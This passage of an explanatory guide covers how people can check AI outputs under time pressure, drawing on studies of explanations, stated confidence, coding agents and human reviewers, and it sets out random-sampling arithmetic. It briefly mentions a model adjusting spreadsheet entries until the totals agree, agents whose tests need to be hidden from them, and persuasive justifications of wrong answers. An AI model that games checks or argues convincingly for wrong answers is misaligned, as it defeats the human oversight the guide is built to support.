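| Accepted answers that were right | 89% | 91% | 79% |

The three groups made correct judgements at similar rates, and the differences could be due to chance. But the groups differed greatly in the errors they caught. When most answers are right, someone who accepts nearly everything will still score well, and the people given explanations did roughly that.

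Irons and colleagues told the model that wrote the explanations to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that it would say whether it thought the answer was correct. Explanations from a model with neutral instructions might do less harm. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, although their lead over the passage group could be due to chance. So a short quotation is a good aid for checking a place name, but checking a summary of the main findings may require the whole document.

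Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked what would make a model's reasoning easier to check. Their score averages a reader's accuracy over four groups of cases, split by whether the model's answer was right and whether a judge who saw only the answer judged it correctly. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however good the model is. Most of the readers were LLM judges, because human judgements are slow to collect.

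More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because readers missed more of their wrong answers. Rewriting the reasoning as numbered steps, in plainer words or with more hedging made no consistent difference. Adding new information helped. In mathematics, a model compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked apparent errors. These additions raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.09. In a small test, the original reasoning didn't help the 19 students, who were right 84% of the time without it and 81% with it.

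Similarly, *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) reports that programmers edited faster when a tool highlighted code that probably needed changing, but not when it highlighted code to which the model had assigned a low probability.

A model's stated confidence can show people which items they can skip checking, if it tracks accuracy. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran four models on six kinds of document work common in financial firms and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. Without stated confidence, a person would have to review all of it, since nothing distinguished one item from another. When the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share fell to 49%, although the remaining errors exceeded 1% in 3 of 20 tests.

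Ahuja set the cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Without such a test, a user can't tell how reliable a confidence figure is. On summaries of real fund documents, the models' confidence was barely better than chance at separating right claims from wrong ones. People also interpret these figures differently. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate.

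When time is short, it is better to ask an assistant for the passage a claim is based on, with the sentences around it, than for an explanation of why the claim is true.

### What a finished product can hide

Looking at the result is often the quickest check, and sometimes it is enough, but it can miss problems, as Wang and Wang (2026) show in *The Observability Gap*. They had a coding agent write programs that build a 3D scene with a house, trees and one or two cars. A person looked at the picture, never at the code, and told the agent what was wrong. The researchers tried vague, medium and detailed instructions, with ten runs of each, and no run produced a faultless scene.

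In the clearest case, the agent's program tested each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Every tree touches the ground, so no position was acceptable, and the program ran out of time before placing any trees or cars. The reviewer could see only that they were missing. The agent then rewrote the code so that the trees and cars appeared, but they overlapped the house because the new code no longer tested for collisions with it. When the reviewer reported the overlap, the agent went back to testing for collisions with everything, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

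One extra instruction to leave the ground out of the collision test ended the cycle. With it, the agent succeeded within three rounds in all three new attempts.

Ding and colleagues conclude from this experiment that "a human check is only as strong as the layer it can observe". This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, which comes from one kind of task and one reviewer. The reviewer also rejected every faulty scene, so looking at the picture worked for filtering, although it failed to guide repairs.

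Other work shows faults getting past the reviewer altogether. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one person running a platform that AI agents had built. Trying out the software before release worked well for anything visible on screen. The clearest failures were in areas such as backups and monitoring, where the only evidence came from other software.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 programmers. On some tasks, a coding agent delivered a program with a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. When they failed and rated their confidence that the program was right, they gave it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

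The programmers did some checking of their own in all but six of the 71 cases, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it. Programmers fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they produced evidence that revealed it, and in two of the other 36. A defect is hard to fix when no test reveals it, but better programmers probably also think of better tests, so the choice of test may not account for the whole gap.

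### A routine for limited time

1. **Rank the claims by the cost of an error.** Delete any claim you don't need, which is quicker than checking it.
2. **Pick the check most likely to expose each costly mistake.** Ask how the claim would probably go wrong, and what you would then see. For the bill, that question leads to the refund.
3. **Sample the rest at random.** Use a random number generator, because people choosing by eye tend to pick claims that are easy to check or that already look odd.
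4. **Widen the search after any failure.** Look first for other claims with the same likely cause, then draw a new sample.

Suppose the manager of a community centre has an hour to check a funding application that a model has drafted. It contains 46 claims. An error in any of six of them, including the centre's eligibility and the total budget, could get the application rejected. She spends five minutes on each of these six, reading the funder's rules and adding up the original quotes. That leaves half an hour for the other 40, enough to check ten at three minutes each.

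Suppose four of the 40 are wrong. The chance that the first wrong claim is among the 30 she doesn't read is 30/40. If it is, 29 unread places remain among the other 39 claims, so the chance for the second is 29/39, and so on:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

She therefore has a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four errors. The table gives this chance for other numbers.

| Claims checked, of 40 | If 1 is wrong | If 4 are wrong | If 8 are wrong |
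|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 70% | 92% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | over 99% |
| 30 | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |

A clean sample of ten is weak evidence that all 40 claims are correct. If the manager had thought four errors and no errors equally likely, finding nothing wrong in the sample would raise the chance of no errors from 50% to only 77%. Even if there were nine errors, she would miss them all about 5% of the time. These figures assume that she recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding at least one of four errors drops from 70% to 42%.

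A random sample is much more likely to reveal a draft that is bad throughout than to catch a single mistake, so each of the six high-stakes claims needs to be checked individually.

Suppose one of the ten claims gives an attendance figure from the wrong year. One error in ten suggests about three more among the 30 unchecked claims. The manager should check every other attendance figure, since the model may have used the same outdated report for all of them, and then sample another ten of the remaining claims. If that sample also contains an error, she should either check all the rest or cut the claims she has no time to check.

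Settling these rules beforehand helps because alertness may fade quickly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who had just seen the agent make a visible mistake fixed the next hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### The five steps applied to four outputs

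| Step | Medical answer | Spreadsheet | Code | Claimed breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with the check | Does the source cover this drug, dose and patient? | A correct total can hide costs in the wrong category | Do the tests include refunds and other awkward cases? | Does the proof or experiment cover the headline claim? |
| Look for shared mistakes | Ask a pharmacist or read the official leaflet | Go back to the original invoices | Work out expected results from the specification | Look for tests by outsiders with their own tools |
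| Allow for selection and training | Did you rephrase the question until you liked the answer? | Did the model adjust entries until the totals agreed? | Keep a few tests hidden from the agent | How many problems did the model attempt? |
| Measure false passes | Try the assistant on questions your doctor has already answered | Change one entry and see whether the check notices | Plant a bug and run the tests | Has this kind of test rejected earlier claims? |
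| Confirm the run and its effect | Open the source yourself | Recalculate after the last edit | Run the tests on the final version | Read the outside report and see what the developers changed |

Few people will fill in a whole column for an everyday question. If the answer would change what medicine someone takes, calling the pharmacist is worth more than all the other checks in the column. For a spreadsheet, Ahuja's results suggest starting with the calculations. The models he tested copied fields out of documents without error, but when they reconciled an account balance with a list of transactions, only 80% of their answers were right. One weak model accounts for much of that shortfall, and the documents were cleaner than real ones.

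Answer keys can also be wrong. Two models lost marks for correct answers because of an error in one of Ahuja's keys, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. He noticed the error only because the result seemed implausible. When a check and an output disagree, it is worth taking a minute to ask which is wrong.

### When no adequate check exists

When no available check would expose a mistake, confidence in the answer should stay at the model's usual accuracy on similar questions. If that accuracy is unknown, it is safer to treat the answer as a suggestion.

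Whether to act on it depends on the stakes. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of tax question right 70% of the time. Relying on its answer saves a £100 accountant's fee, but a wrong answer leads to a £1,000 loss. The average result is

0.7 × £100 − 0.3 × £1,000 = −£230

so it is better to pay the accountant. Relying on the model would break even only if it were right about 91% of the time. If a mistake cost just £50, the same 70% would be good enough.

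People who don't have time to check an output can often limit the harm a mistake would do. An unchecked translation is fine for a menu but risky for a lease. A programmer can run unchecked code on a copy of the data, where a bug won't destroy anything important. A manager can use an unchecked market estimate to decide which suppliers to call, but leave it out of the contract.

If the decision is expensive and hard to undo, it is worth asking someone who would recognise a wrong answer. It helps to show them the original material and the question before they see the model's answer.

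### Whether users should have to do this

Checking is a lot of work for people who turned to AI to save time. One respondent told Kelley and colleagues that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". The researchers, several of whom work at Google, are wary of placing too much of the burden on users. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) calls for coding tools that choose evidence to suit the task and the user. For example, a tool could give a short summary of how a data program handled missing values.

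The objection is right about much of the work. Measuring a low false-pass rate takes hundreds of outputs known to be wrong, which no ordinary user has. A provider can collect them once for everyone. Providers can also show the passage behind each claim, keep logs that the model can't edit, and publish how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Ahuja advises firms to ask a vendor whether the tool can detect its own errors and whether anyone can trace its citations, because those answers determine how much work is left for staff.

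Handing the duty to an institution helps less if the institution appoints one person to approve everything. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that such rules assume reviewers can keep up, and that review becomes nominal once there is more than they can read. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each claim gets through 140 in a seven-hour day, and a model can write that many in minutes.

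Rules that require human oversight have a poor record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions these policies gave them. An institution that wants its checks to work has to limit the output to what its reviewers can examine and give them the power to stop it.

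Some of this work still falls to the user. A provider can test whether its model gets dates right, but the provider can't know that a particular date in a letter is a court deadline.
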